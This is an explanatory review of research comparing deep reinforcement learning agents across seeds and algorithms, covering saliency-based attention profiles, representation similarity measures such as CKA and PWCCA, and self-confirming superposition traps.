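To compare whole groups of agents, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced each agent's saliency maps to a few numbers, one per object. They mark the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, in a set of 50 screens. The attention profile of object $o_j$ is

$$h(o_j)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k^{\text{(output)}}(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x).$$

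Here $X$ is the set of screens and $k$ is a neuron in the last hidden layer. $R_k^{\text{(output)}}(x)$ is that neuron's relevance to the output, and $R_j^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of the object's pixels to the neuron. The set $S$ contains enough of the most relevant neurons to account for at least 90% of the total relevance.

Suppose that, for a single screen, three neurons have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two reach 90%, so the calculation drops the third:

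| Object | Neuron A (relevance 0.6) | Neuron B (relevance 0.3) | Profile $h$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45 | 50% |
| Ball | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.27 | 30% |
| Paddle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 20% |

Because the profile adds up pixels, an object can have a high share just because it is large. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share was higher even before training. A 50% share for bricks therefore doesn't mean that bricks matter most to an agent. Comparisons between agents are safer because every agent is measured on the same screens.

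### Four algorithms, ten agents each

Beylier and colleagues trained agents with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of just the average. They used four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man) and ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm, which made 160 agents. The networks were the same apart from the output layer.

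Early in training, attention developed similarly under all four algorithms. In Breakout, it moved away from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and paddle, before the agents' results improved much. Later the algorithms diverged:

| Algorithm | Attention on bricks | Final score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | About 20% | About 400 | Almost none |
| PPO | About 20% | About 400 | Almost none |
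| DQN | About 60% | About 200 | Near-total failure |
| QR-DQN | About 60% | About 400 | Near-total failure |

The last column comes from an experiment of the kind that Atrey and colleagues had called for. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{perturbed}}-r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and −1 if the agent scores nothing. For DQN and QR-DQN it approached −1. As a control, they recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any algorithm. QR-DQN is the most telling case, because its agents scored as well as the A2C and PPO agents on the normal game and failed only when the bricks changed.

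Part of the difference in attention could come from what the networks output. Predicting future reward requires information about the remaining bricks, while the ball and paddle may be enough for choosing an action. Greydanus and colleagues saw a similar contrast inside a single Breakout agent, where the map for its value estimate highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent was tunnelling, and the map for its choice of action highlighted the ball and paddle. But the recolouring experiment shows that the difference affects how the agents play, so it is not just an artefact of measurement.

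Beylier and colleagues also repeated the analysis of Breakout and Space Invaders with three other saliency methods, two gradient-based and one perturbation-based, using five agents per algorithm. The algorithms still differed, and DQN and QR-DQN still favoured the bricks, but the exact shares changed. One gradient method gave the bricks more weight in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did.

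### Is it the algorithm or the replay buffer?

Beylier and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a learning rule together with its hyperparameters. The four groups differed in learning rule, learning rate and other settings, so the experiment compares four training setups.

The size of DQN's replay buffer explains much of its attention to bricks. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Beylier and colleagues trained DQN agents with buffers of different sizes. With buffers of 100,000 or a million transitions, about 60% of attention went to the bricks. With a smaller buffer, the share fell to about 25%, close to that of A2C and PPO. The small-buffer agents also coped better with recoloured bricks and scored about as well on the normal game. A small buffer holds mostly recent play, as does the training data of A2C and PPO.

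This test used only three agents per buffer size. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to that algorithm's reliance on bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also found that buffer size changes what DQN agents attend to in Breakout. With a buffer of five million transitions, attention shifted to the tunnel later and more abruptly than with 50,000, and ended up more concentrated there. They suggest that a large buffer delays the shift because it keeps poorly played early games in the training data for longer.

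DQN agents therefore rely on the bricks when trained with the usual buffer sizes, but probably not when trained with a small buffer.

### What the similarity test establishes

Beylier and colleagues tested the differences between algorithms with ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). For each game, they calculated the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents. Forty agents make 780 pairs, which the test ranks from most to least similar. The test statistic, as the online statistics text *Group Comparisons* defines it, is

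$$R=\frac{\bar r_B-\bar r_W}{n(n-1)/4},$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs from different algorithms, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs from the same algorithm, and $n$ is the number of agents. $R$ is 1 if every same-algorithm pair is more similar than every mixed pair, and 0 if the algorithm makes no difference to the ranks.

$R$ was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man. The test shuffled the algorithm labels 99 times and recalculated $R$ each time to check whether chance could explain these values. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles.

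These high values show that two agents trained with the same algorithm usually have more similar profiles than two agents trained with different ones, but not that every seed agrees. If 39 of the 40 agents clustered tightly by algorithm and one DQN agent attended to exactly the same objects as the PPO agents, $R$ would still be about 0.9 or higher. The test can also give a significant result because one group is more spread out than another, even if their typical profiles are alike.

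The distances between agents of the same algorithm would be more informative, but Beylier and colleagues show them only in a plot, without numerical values. They also don't report how many of the ten DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks, so readers can't judge how common this was.

The profile is also coarse, because it records which objects matter to an agent but not which of their properties matter. For example, two maze agents could attend to the same yellow line through different colour channels. Atari preprocessing usually converts screens to greyscale, which rules out this difference, but agents with matching profiles may still act differently or represent the objects differently internally.

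### Changing the reward in Pong

Beylier and colleagues next kept the algorithm fixed and changed the reward. They built three versions of Pong and trained 50 A2C agents on each:

- **Baseline:** one ball, with a point gained for scoring and a point lost for missing.
- **Distractor:** a second ball that earns and costs nothing.
- **Dual:** a second ball that earns a point each time the agent hits it and costs a point each time the agent misses it.

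In the distractor version, the agents attended mainly to the first ball but never entirely ignored the second. In the dual version, they attended mainly to the second ball. Comparing the 100 agents from these two versions gave an $R$ of 0.97, so attention differed even more clearly between versions than it had between algorithms.

To test whether attention matched behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball they attended to more, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents from the distractor version still sometimes chased the worthless ball.

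The two versions also differ in how the second ball moves, not just in its reward. In the dual version, it passes straight through the opponent's paddle, while in the distractor version it bounces off. Some of the shift in attention could therefore come from the ball's motion. Training agents on the dual version with the second ball's reward removed would separate the two explanations.

With 50 agents per version, the difference at least can't come from a few unusual seeds. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of simulated driving, compared only three agents, each trained with a different reward. It found that one with a navigation reward gave 4.7 times as much attention to its planned route as one without. The study tested the agents in 50 traffic scenarios, but with only one agent per reward, the gap could be due to the reward, the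 seed or both.

### Three agents or ten?

In their last experiment, Beylier and colleagues used PPO to train agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. One task was to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen, and the other was to park a remote-controlled car using a joystick. The agents received images as well as proprioception, the sense of the arm's position and movement. Vision became more important in both tasks as training went on.

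The paper is inconsistent about how many agents this result is based on. The main text and an appendix caption give three per task, but the main figure's caption gives ten. Three is the safer assumption, and it makes the arm result much weaker evidence about other seeds than the Atari and Pong results.

In a follow-up on the button task, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that moved. The second group paid significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009), which fits their suggestion that agents with fixed buttons learn where to reach and have little need to look. A repeat with gradient maps found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the groups differed in skill as well as in their need to look at the buttons.

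## Internal representations across seeds and algorithms

To learn how an agent encodes the objects it attends to, which saliency maps don't show, researchers look at activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce in response to an input. The activations of one layer are that layer's representation of the input. There is less evidence about how representations vary between seeds than about how attention does, and the clearest reported difference between DQN and PPO appears to come from comparing one network trained with each algorithm.

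### Why neurons cannot be matched by position

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so the first neuron in one network need not match the first neuron in another. Swapping two neurons, together with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 128 neurons has 128! equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 200 digits. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence.

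Reordering the neurons to find the best match doesn't always help, because one network may encode in a single neuron what another spreads over many. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show why this can happen in a layer that feeds directly into the output. If $h(x)$ is the layer's activations and $W$ is the output weights, then for any invertible matrix $V$,

$$(WV^{-1})(Vh(x))=Wh(x).$$

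A second network could therefore contain any such mixture $Vh(x)$ of the first network's neurons and still produce exactly the same outputs.

### Four measures of similarity

The usual solution is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define the main measures:

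- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates how far apart each network places every pair of inputs, then checks whether the two networks rank the pairs in the same order. It originated in neuroscience.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for neural networks.
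- Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds combinations of neurons in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. It averages the correlations, giving more weight to the combinations that account for more of the activity.
- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ inputs that each network represents most like a given input, and calculates what share of them the two networks have in common.

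The formula for CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

$K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the first network's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, after subtracting each neuron's average activation. $L_{ij}$ is the same quantity for the second network.

Suppose that three agents, each with two neurons, process the same four game states:

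| State | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Agents A and B both group state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, but their neurons are in the opposite order. Agent C groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. In each agent, $K_{ij}$ is 0.5 for two states in the same group and −0.5 for two states in different groups. A and B have identical tables, so their CKA is 1. The tables of A and C agree in 8 of the 16 entries and have opposite signs in the other 8, so the numerator is 0. The other measures give similar results:

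| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and C, averaged over all shuffles of C's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first neurons | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap ($k=1$) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Matching neurons by position makes A and B look like opposites, although they draw the same distinctions.

The measures can give different results for larger networks. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change CKA, but stretching them in some direction lowers it, even if the next layer undoes the stretching. Such stretching doesn't change canonical correlations. Shi and colleagues proved that CKA can fall this way between runs of a simple linear network. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two runs that compute identical outputs almost always have a CKA below 1. A low CKA between two seeds therefore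 doesn't prove that they encode different information.

### The score expected by chance

The last column of the table gives the scores that unrelated representations would get on average. Shuffling pairs each state in one network with a random state in the other, which breaks the link between the two networks. A CKA of 1/3 would therefore be no evidence of similarity in this example.

For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs it is only 1%. For CKA, Shi and colleagues give the chance score as

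$$\frac{\sqrt{d_1 d_2}}{n-1},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the networks' participation ratios, roughly the number of independent directions in which their activations vary. In the example, each agent's activations vary in one direction and there are four states, which gives 1/3. Two unrelated networks with 100 effective dimensions each, tested on 500 inputs, would have a CKA of about 0.2. A debiased version of CKA has a chance score of zero.

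Networks with wider layers can score as more similar than narrow ones merely because of their width. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs many times and checking whether the real score exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones. They also warn against comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting only the best match. Two five-layer networks give 25 comparisons, and the highest of 25 chance scores will usually be well above the average. They correct for this by also picking the best match in each shuffled version. Shi and colleagues object that this can overcorrect, because the layer with the highest chance score then sets the threshold for all the others. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in similarity into a falling one.

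In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, using two types of network with three seeds each. Keshari then compared each network's activations on 1,024 screens from training levels with those on 1,024 screens from new levels. In one game, the average CKA similarity was 0.144 for one type and 0.042 for the other, a ratio of 3.44. Dividing each score by its chance level reduced the ratio to 1.14, with a range of 0.95 to 1.48 across the three seeds.

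More fundamentally, as Keshari points out, the comparison was invalid because CKA requires both networks, or both conditions, to process the same inputs in the same order, and here each training screen was paired with an unrelated screen. The scores exceeded chance only because the paired screens came from the same moment of an episode. Comparing training screens with other training screens from matching moments gave almost the same result.

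Comparing two agents' representations requires a common set of inputs, which is awkward to choose in reinforcement learning because two agents rarely visit the same states. If all the inputs come from one agent's games, the other agent may never have encountered anything like them. In a small maze, researchers can avoid the problem by using every possible state.

### The Atari Model Zoo

An early large comparison avoided the problem of matching hidden neurons by comparing other aspects of the agents. In the preprint *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released agents trained on 55 Atari games with seven algorithms and at least three runs of each. Two algorithms were policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA, but not PPO), three were value-based (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X), and two were evolutionary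 (ES and a genetic algorithm). Evolutionary algorithms try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score. All the networks had three convolutional layers of the same design.

The first layer is the easiest to compare between runs, because its weights connect directly to the pixels. Each of its filters is a pattern of weights over a small patch of the four most recent frames. In agents trained with gradient-based algorithms, the filters sometimes resembled edge detectors, and they gave the latest frame more weight than earlier ones. The evolutionary algorithms produced filters that were less regular, even in agents with competitive scores, and that did not weight the latest frame more heavily. Such and colleagues compared the frame weights in a sample of games, averaging over three runs of each algorithm per game.

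The filters also depended on whether the agent had learned anything. DQN and A2C often failed at the game Venture, and when they did, their filters looked more like random noise. This was consistent across runs. Differences in filters between algorithms can therefore reflect how well the agents learned as well as which algorithm trained them.

Such and colleagues also found a neuron in an Ape-X agent that tracked the player's submarine in the game Seaquest. They found no similarly specialised neuron in the evolutionary agents. One example shows that Ape-X can produce a submarine detector, but not how often it does.

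To test whether each algorithm had a recognisable style, they trained image classifiers to look at a single frame of play and name the algorithm that had produced it. They did this for 13 games and measured accuracy with the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of the frames attributed to an algorithm that really came from it, and recall is the share of that algorithm's frames that the classifier recognised. The average over algorithms ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five other games. Random guessing among seven algorithms would score about 0.14.

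These scores probably overstate how recognisable an algorithm is. The researchers set aside 20% of the frames for testing, but they don't mention setting aside whole runs. If frames from the same run appeared in both training and testing, the classifier could have learned to recognise each of the three runs. It might then fail on a fourth run of the same algorithm. Training on two runs and testing on the third would show whether an algorithm's runs share a style.

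Seaquest provides better evidence. The player must shoot fish and return to the surface for oxygen. All nine agents trained with A2C, ES or the genetic algorithm (three runs each) learned the same weak strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out, while the value-based agents played in more sophisticated ways. The classifier often confused A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm with each other. Neither the seed nor the choice among these three quite different algorithms made a visible difference to the strategy. But the classifier and the videos show only which states the agents visited, so the nine agents could still have different internal representations.

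### A new task or just a new seed?

*Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (Wijmans, Straub and colleagues, 2020) examined whether agents that learn different tasks also learn different visual representations, using differences between seeds as a baseline. The agents, all trained with PPO, moved through realistic 3D scans of homes and offices. They received camera images and the name of an object, such as "fridge", and had to find it.

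The researchers randomly divided the target objects into two halves, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$, and trained several networks on each half with different seeds. They then calculated the PWCCA distance between networks at every layer of the visual system:

$$D=1-\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\rho_k}{\sum_k\alpha_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the $k$-th matched pair of neuron combinations and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. A distance of, say, 0.3 means little by itself, since PWCCA has no natural units. Wijmans and colleagues therefore compared the distance between an $\mathcal{A}$ network and a $\mathcal{B}$ network with the distance between two networks trained on the same half. If the task shaped the visual representation, networks trained on different halves should have been further apart.

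Wijmans and colleagues found that changing the target objects altered the visual representations no more than changing the seed did, averaged over three ways of dividing the objects. They found similar results in four other environments and with a second type of network. Changing the furniture layout also had no measurable effect on the representations of agents trained to reach a given location in the same apartment.

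This result doesn't mean that different seeds produced the same representation, because large differences between seeds would make a modest effect of the task hard to detect. The study also doesn't report how many networks were trained on each half, so it is unclear how many independent runs support the result.

A further experiment suggests that the representations were at least interchangeable in practice. Wijmans and colleagues froze the visual system of a network trained on $\mathcal{A}$ and trained only the rest of the network to find the objects in $\mathcal{B}$. Across five seeds, this took less training than learning $\mathcal{B}$ from scratch. They chose to put about 80% of the network's weights in the visual system because a larger policy network could have solved the task even with an untrained visual system.

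They caution that their two tasks were very similar. Finding a fridge and finding a sofa both require an agent to recognise furniture and avoid walls. The result may not extend to tasks that require different visual information, such as the versions of Pong in which a changed reward shifted the agents' attention to another ball.

### What DQN and PPO treat as similar

All the navigation agents were trained with PPO, so comparing them can't show whether the algorithm affects the representation. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares DQN with PPO in a maze that neuroscientists had used to study mice. The agent sees the maze from above and must choose between two paths six times to reach the goal. The paper examines which positions each network represents as similar.

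They considered two ways of grouping positions. One puts together states that are equivalent in the task. Imagine a grid of two by two squares with the goal in the top right corner. The top left and bottom right squares are mirror images, since each is one step from the goal. The agent has to go right from one and up from the other, but the problem is otherwise the same. Formally, a symmetry consists of a map $g_s$ on states and a map $g_a$ on actions that preserve the transition probabilities and rewards:

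$$P(s,a,s')=P(g_s(s),g_a(a),g_s(s')),\qquad r(s,a)=r(g_s(s),g_a(a)).$$

Two states are equivalent if a symmetry maps one to the other. In the theory of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the resulting simplification of the task is called an MDP homomorphism.

The alternative is to group states that share a best action. In the small grid, the bottom left and top left squares could be in the same group, because going right is a best move from both.

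Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN and a PPO network with the same layers up to the output until both solved the maze consistently. They recorded the activations for every state and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of states, which is high when the two activation patterns point in the same direction. This method avoids matching neurons between networks because it only compares states within the same network. They then compared the average similarity within each grouping with the average over all pairs.

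The DQN network represented equivalent states similarly, but this was much less true of states that shared a best action. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Halvagal and colleagues attribute this difference to what each algorithm learns to output. DQN predicts future reward, which is the same for equivalent states, while PPO has to choose an action. PPO also estimates value from the same hidden layers it uses to choose actions, but its estimates were less accurate than DQN's, and the training signal for actions seems to have had more influence on those layers.

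The researchers acknowledge, however, that in this maze grouping states by value gives the same result as grouping them by equivalence. The experiment therefore can't show whether DQN detects the task's symmetry or just assigns similar representations to states with similar values.

Grouping states by equivalence overlaps with grouping them by best action, which could have made the comparison misleading. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% are equivalent in the task and 30% share a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also share a best action, so a network that groups equivalent states will also show some similarity between same-action states. This explains the weak similarity between same-action states in the DQN network. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent, so the strong grouping by action in the PPO network can't be a side effect of grouping equivalent states.

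### Is the replay buffer responsible?

The size of the replay buffer explained much of DQN's attention to the bricks in Breakout, so replay could also explain how DQN groups states.

Halvagal and colleagues tested this with a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns to predict reward, like DQN, but learns only from its current behaviour, like PPO. If replay caused the difference, Deep SARSA should have resembled PPO. Instead, it grouped equivalent states as DQN did and showed only weak grouping by action. This supports the explanation that the difference comes from what the network learns to predict.

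The control differed from the original experiment because SARSA needed a smaller maze with four choices, random starting positions and an extra reward for getting closer to the goal. The researchers retrained DQN and PPO in the smaller maze but don't make clear whether these agents also received the extra reward. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so a reward based on distance could itself encourage a network to group them.

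### Cartpole and Pong

The difference between DQN and PPO was less clear in two other environments. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Halvagal and colleagues paired 500 random states with their mirror images as a substitute for equivalent states. Only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs of states. A shared action is unlikely to explain this, because mirrored states normally require pushes in opposite directions.

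PPO grouped states by action in every environment. In Cartpole, both algorithms did so strongly, so the claim that DQN does not group states by action failed there.

In Pong, the researchers flipped the screen from top to bottom. DQN represented a screen and its flipped version as slightly more similar than a random pair of screens, but PPO did not. PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers, and most strongly in the part of the network that outputs the action, where such grouping is expected. The weaker results may be partly due to the test, since mirror images capture only some of the symmetries in these games.

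### How many networks support the comparison

The number of networks behind each result is small or unknown:

| Result | Networks tested |
|---|---|
| Main maze | One DQN and one PPO |
| Smaller maze, with SARSA | Number not given |
| Cartpole | Number not given |
| Pong | Ready-made DQN and PPO networks, number not given |
| Transfer between Atari games | Three seeds per combination |

The main maze analysis covers every state, so it describes the two networks thoroughly, but it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the seed. Another DQN run might group states by action, or the strength of the grouping might vary so much between runs that the ranges for the two algorithms overlap.

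The other experiments make it less likely that the seed alone explains the result. DQN grouped equivalent or mirrored states more than PPO did in the main maze, the smaller maze, Cartpole and Pong. If only chance decided which network showed more grouping, all four comparisons would favour DQN one time in 16. This is suggestive but weak evidence for a general claim about the two algorithms, and it can't be used to estimate what share of DQN runs would show the pattern in any one environment.

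The transfer experiment used three seeds, but it measured scores rather than representations. Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's grouping to be useful in other games with similar symmetries. They trained agents on Breakout, Pong or Space Invaders, replaced the output layer, and continued training on one of the other two games. DQN agents with this earlier training outscored those without it in five of the six pairings of first and second game, in one case by only 0.01 points. PPO agents benefited in one of the six.

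Many of these differences are small compared with the variation in the scores. For example, DQN's average in Breakout rose from 4.15 to 4.90 after training on Pong, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4. The largest change for DQN was a loss of 5.89 points in Pong after training on Space Invaders. Halvagal and colleagues say that more seeds would be preferable and that the experiment shows a correlation between representation and transfer, not causation.

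The maze experiment would be the easiest to repeat, because its networks are small and the states are the same for every agent. Researchers could train ten runs of each algorithm, calculate for each run how much more similar equivalent states are than the average pair of states, and check whether the two sets of ten values overlap.

They would need to look at the individual values as well as the averages, because runs of one algorithm may fall into separate groups. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified task in which each run settles on one of two strategies and its representation adapts to that strategy. If a run has probability $q$ of settling on the first strategy, the representations of two runs match with probability

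$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

When $q$ is one half, half of the pairs match. The average similarity would then lie between the values for matching and non-matching pairs, and would not be typical of either group.

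## Why two runs of one setup can learn different features

Comparing trained networks can show that their representations differ, but not why. One possible cause is that a network often has to represent more features than its layers have dimensions, so some features must share dimensions. Which features share depends on which ones the agent encounters together, and that depends on how the agent behaves. Two runs in which the agent behaves differently early in training could therefore end up with different features.

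### Superposition and interference

A layer with two neurons can store two features separately by using directions at right angles. If it stores a third, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

Suppose features 1 and 2 both lie along the horizontal direction. If feature 1 has the value 3 and feature 2 is absent, the horizontal activation is 3, and the network can read off the right value. If feature 2 is present with the value −1, the activation is 2, which is wrong for both features. This error is called interference. Overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together, and none if they never do.

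A reinforcement learning agent's actions select its training data, so they affect how often features occur together. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which this feedback keeps an agent on a worse policy, even though its representation is the best possible one for the data it collects.

### Three features in two dimensions

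The agent in this model has two actions, S and E, and chooses E with probability $p$. It then observes two of three features and must report their values. After S, it observes either features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability. After E, it observes either features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The agent therefore sees features 1 and 2 together only after E, and features 2 and 3 together only after S.

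Each feature $i$ has a random value $z_i$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a direction $v_i$, which is a vector of length 1 in the plane. When features $i$ and $j$ are present, the activation is $h=v_iz_i+v_jz_j$. The agent estimates $z_i$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_i$:

$$v_i\cdot h=z_i+(v_i\cdot v_j)\,z_j.$$

The last term is the interference. Its expected square is $g_{ij}=(v_i\cdot v_j)^2$, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions on the same line. The estimate of $z_j$ has the same expected error, so the pair costs $2g_{ij}$. Averaging over the two pairs that can follow each action gives the losses

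$$D_S=g_{13}+g_{23},\qquad D_E=g_{12}+g_{13}.$$

The full model also adds noise to $h$, which raises both losses equally. The agent's return is a base reward minus the loss. Training fits the directions to the data that the agent collects, so it minimises

$$L_p=(1-p)D_S+pD_E=p\,g_{12}+g_{13}+(1-p)\,g_{23}.$$

If the agent always chooses S, then $p=0$ and an overlap between features 1 and 2 costs nothing. The best solution puts those two on one line, with feature 3 at right angles. If the agent always chooses E, features 2 and 3 share a line instead. With a base reward of 0 for S and 0.5 for E, the returns are:

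| Features sharing a direction | Return from S | Return from E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (fitted to S) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 (fitted to E) | −1 | 0.5 |

An agent that has always chosen S would lose 0.5 on average by trying E, so its low value estimate for E is accurate for its current representation. But if it switched to E permanently and refitted its features, it would earn 0.5.

### The thresholds near 0.38 and 0.62

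Occasional visits to E do not separate features 1 and 2. To see why, start from the representation fitted to S and turn these two features apart by a small angle $t$. This lowers $g_{12}$ by about $t^2$, which saves $pt^2$. But the features can't both stay at right angles to feature 3, and even the cheapest way of dividing the turn between them costs $\frac{1-p}{2-p}t^2$. Separating them therefore pays only if

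$$p>\frac{1-p}{2-p},\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{3-\sqrt5}{2}\approx0.382.$$

Below this threshold, features 1 and 2 share a line. Swapping the roles of features 1 and 3 gives the other threshold, 0.618, above which features 2 and 3 share a line. Between the two thresholds, all three features have separate but overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues prove that all the best representations for a given $p$ have the same squared overlaps.

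### Two runs on either side of the tipping point

The agent now adjusts its policy to the returns it gets. In the model, $p$ changes at the rate

$$p(1-p)\left[0.5-(g_{12}-g_{23})\right],$$

where the square bracket is the return from E minus the return from S. The model assumes that the agent refits its features perfectly after every change in $p$. The bracket is zero at a tipping point of about $p=0.436$. Two runs that start close together on either side of it develop as follows:

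| | Run starting at $p=0.40$ | Run starting at $p=0.48$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared overlap of features 1 and 2 at the start | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Squared overlap of features 2 and 3 at the start | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Return from E minus return from S at the start | −0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average return at the start | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Final policy | Always S | Always E |
| Features sharing a direction at the end | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
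| Final return | 0 | 0.5 |

In the run that starts at $p = 0.40$, E gives less reward than S, so the agent chooses it less often. Features 1 and 2 then coincide less often, training moves their directions closer together, and E's reward falls further. Once $p$ drops below 0.382, the two directions lie on one line, and E's reward stays 0.5 below S's. In the other run, E gives more reward from the start, so features 2 and 3 coincide less often and their directions end up on one line instead.

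The average return rises throughout both runs, so a learning curve would not show that the run at 0.40 was heading for the worse policy. Shi and colleagues call such an outcome a self-confirming superposition trap. Interference between overlapping features makes a better action look worse, so the agent avoids it, and avoiding it keeps the features overlapping.

Adding a third dimension removes the trap, and so does giving E a base-reward advantage of 1 or more. Forcing the agent to explore by choosing E a fixed share of the time does not remove it if that share is below 38%. The trap also remains when the agent learns separately how to store its features and how to read them, though over a narrower range of reward differences.

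### Agents trained with PPO

Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks with PPO on the same three-feature task, with a base-reward difference of 0.15. These agents learned from reward alone and did not refit their features perfectly. The researchers restricted the representation to 2 dimensions or let it use all 64, and set the agents' initial preference for one action or the other. They trained 100 seeds in each of the four conditions:

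| Dimensions | Initial probability of E | Runs that ended up favouring S | Return from E minus return from S | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 96 of 100 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 of 100 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| 64 | 0.095 | 0 of 100 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0 of 100 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

The measure of interference was how much the network's estimate of one feature changed when the input for another was changed. In all 96 trapped runs, interference was stronger between features 1 and 2 than between features 2 and 3. In all 100 two-dimensional runs that started out favouring E, it was stronger between features 2 and 3. With 64 dimensions, interference was small and every run found the better action.

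In an earlier pilot, 28 of 30 runs were trapped, too few to meet the statistical criterion the researchers had set in advance. They reported this failure and repeated the experiment with new seeds.

### What this says about ordinary seeds

The main contrast in these experiments comes from the agents' initial preferences, not the seed. The researchers chose those preferences deliberately, so agents that started out favouring S and agents that started out favouring E belong to different training setups. Within a setup, the seed rarely mattered. The exception is that four of the 100 runs that started out favouring S escaped. A study with five seeds would have about an 82% chance of missing this outcome.

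Shi and colleagues also isolated the effect of early data. They used four features in two dimensions and arranged the pairs so that every feature appeared equally often after S and after E. They fitted representations to data with either 40% or 60% of observations from E, then let all the agents continue from the same policy, $p=0.5$. The 16 agents with the 40% data all ended up choosing S almost always, while the 16 with the 60% data all chose E. Initial weights varied within each group but did not affect the outcome.

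Ordinary differences between seeds would rarely produce such different data. If an agent chose each action half the time, the share of E in 4,000 observations would typically vary by less than one percentage point. A shift that small could decide the outcome only if the run was already near a tipping point, where feedback would amplify it. The maze agents may also have been near a tipping point when the red and green channels were equally easy to use.

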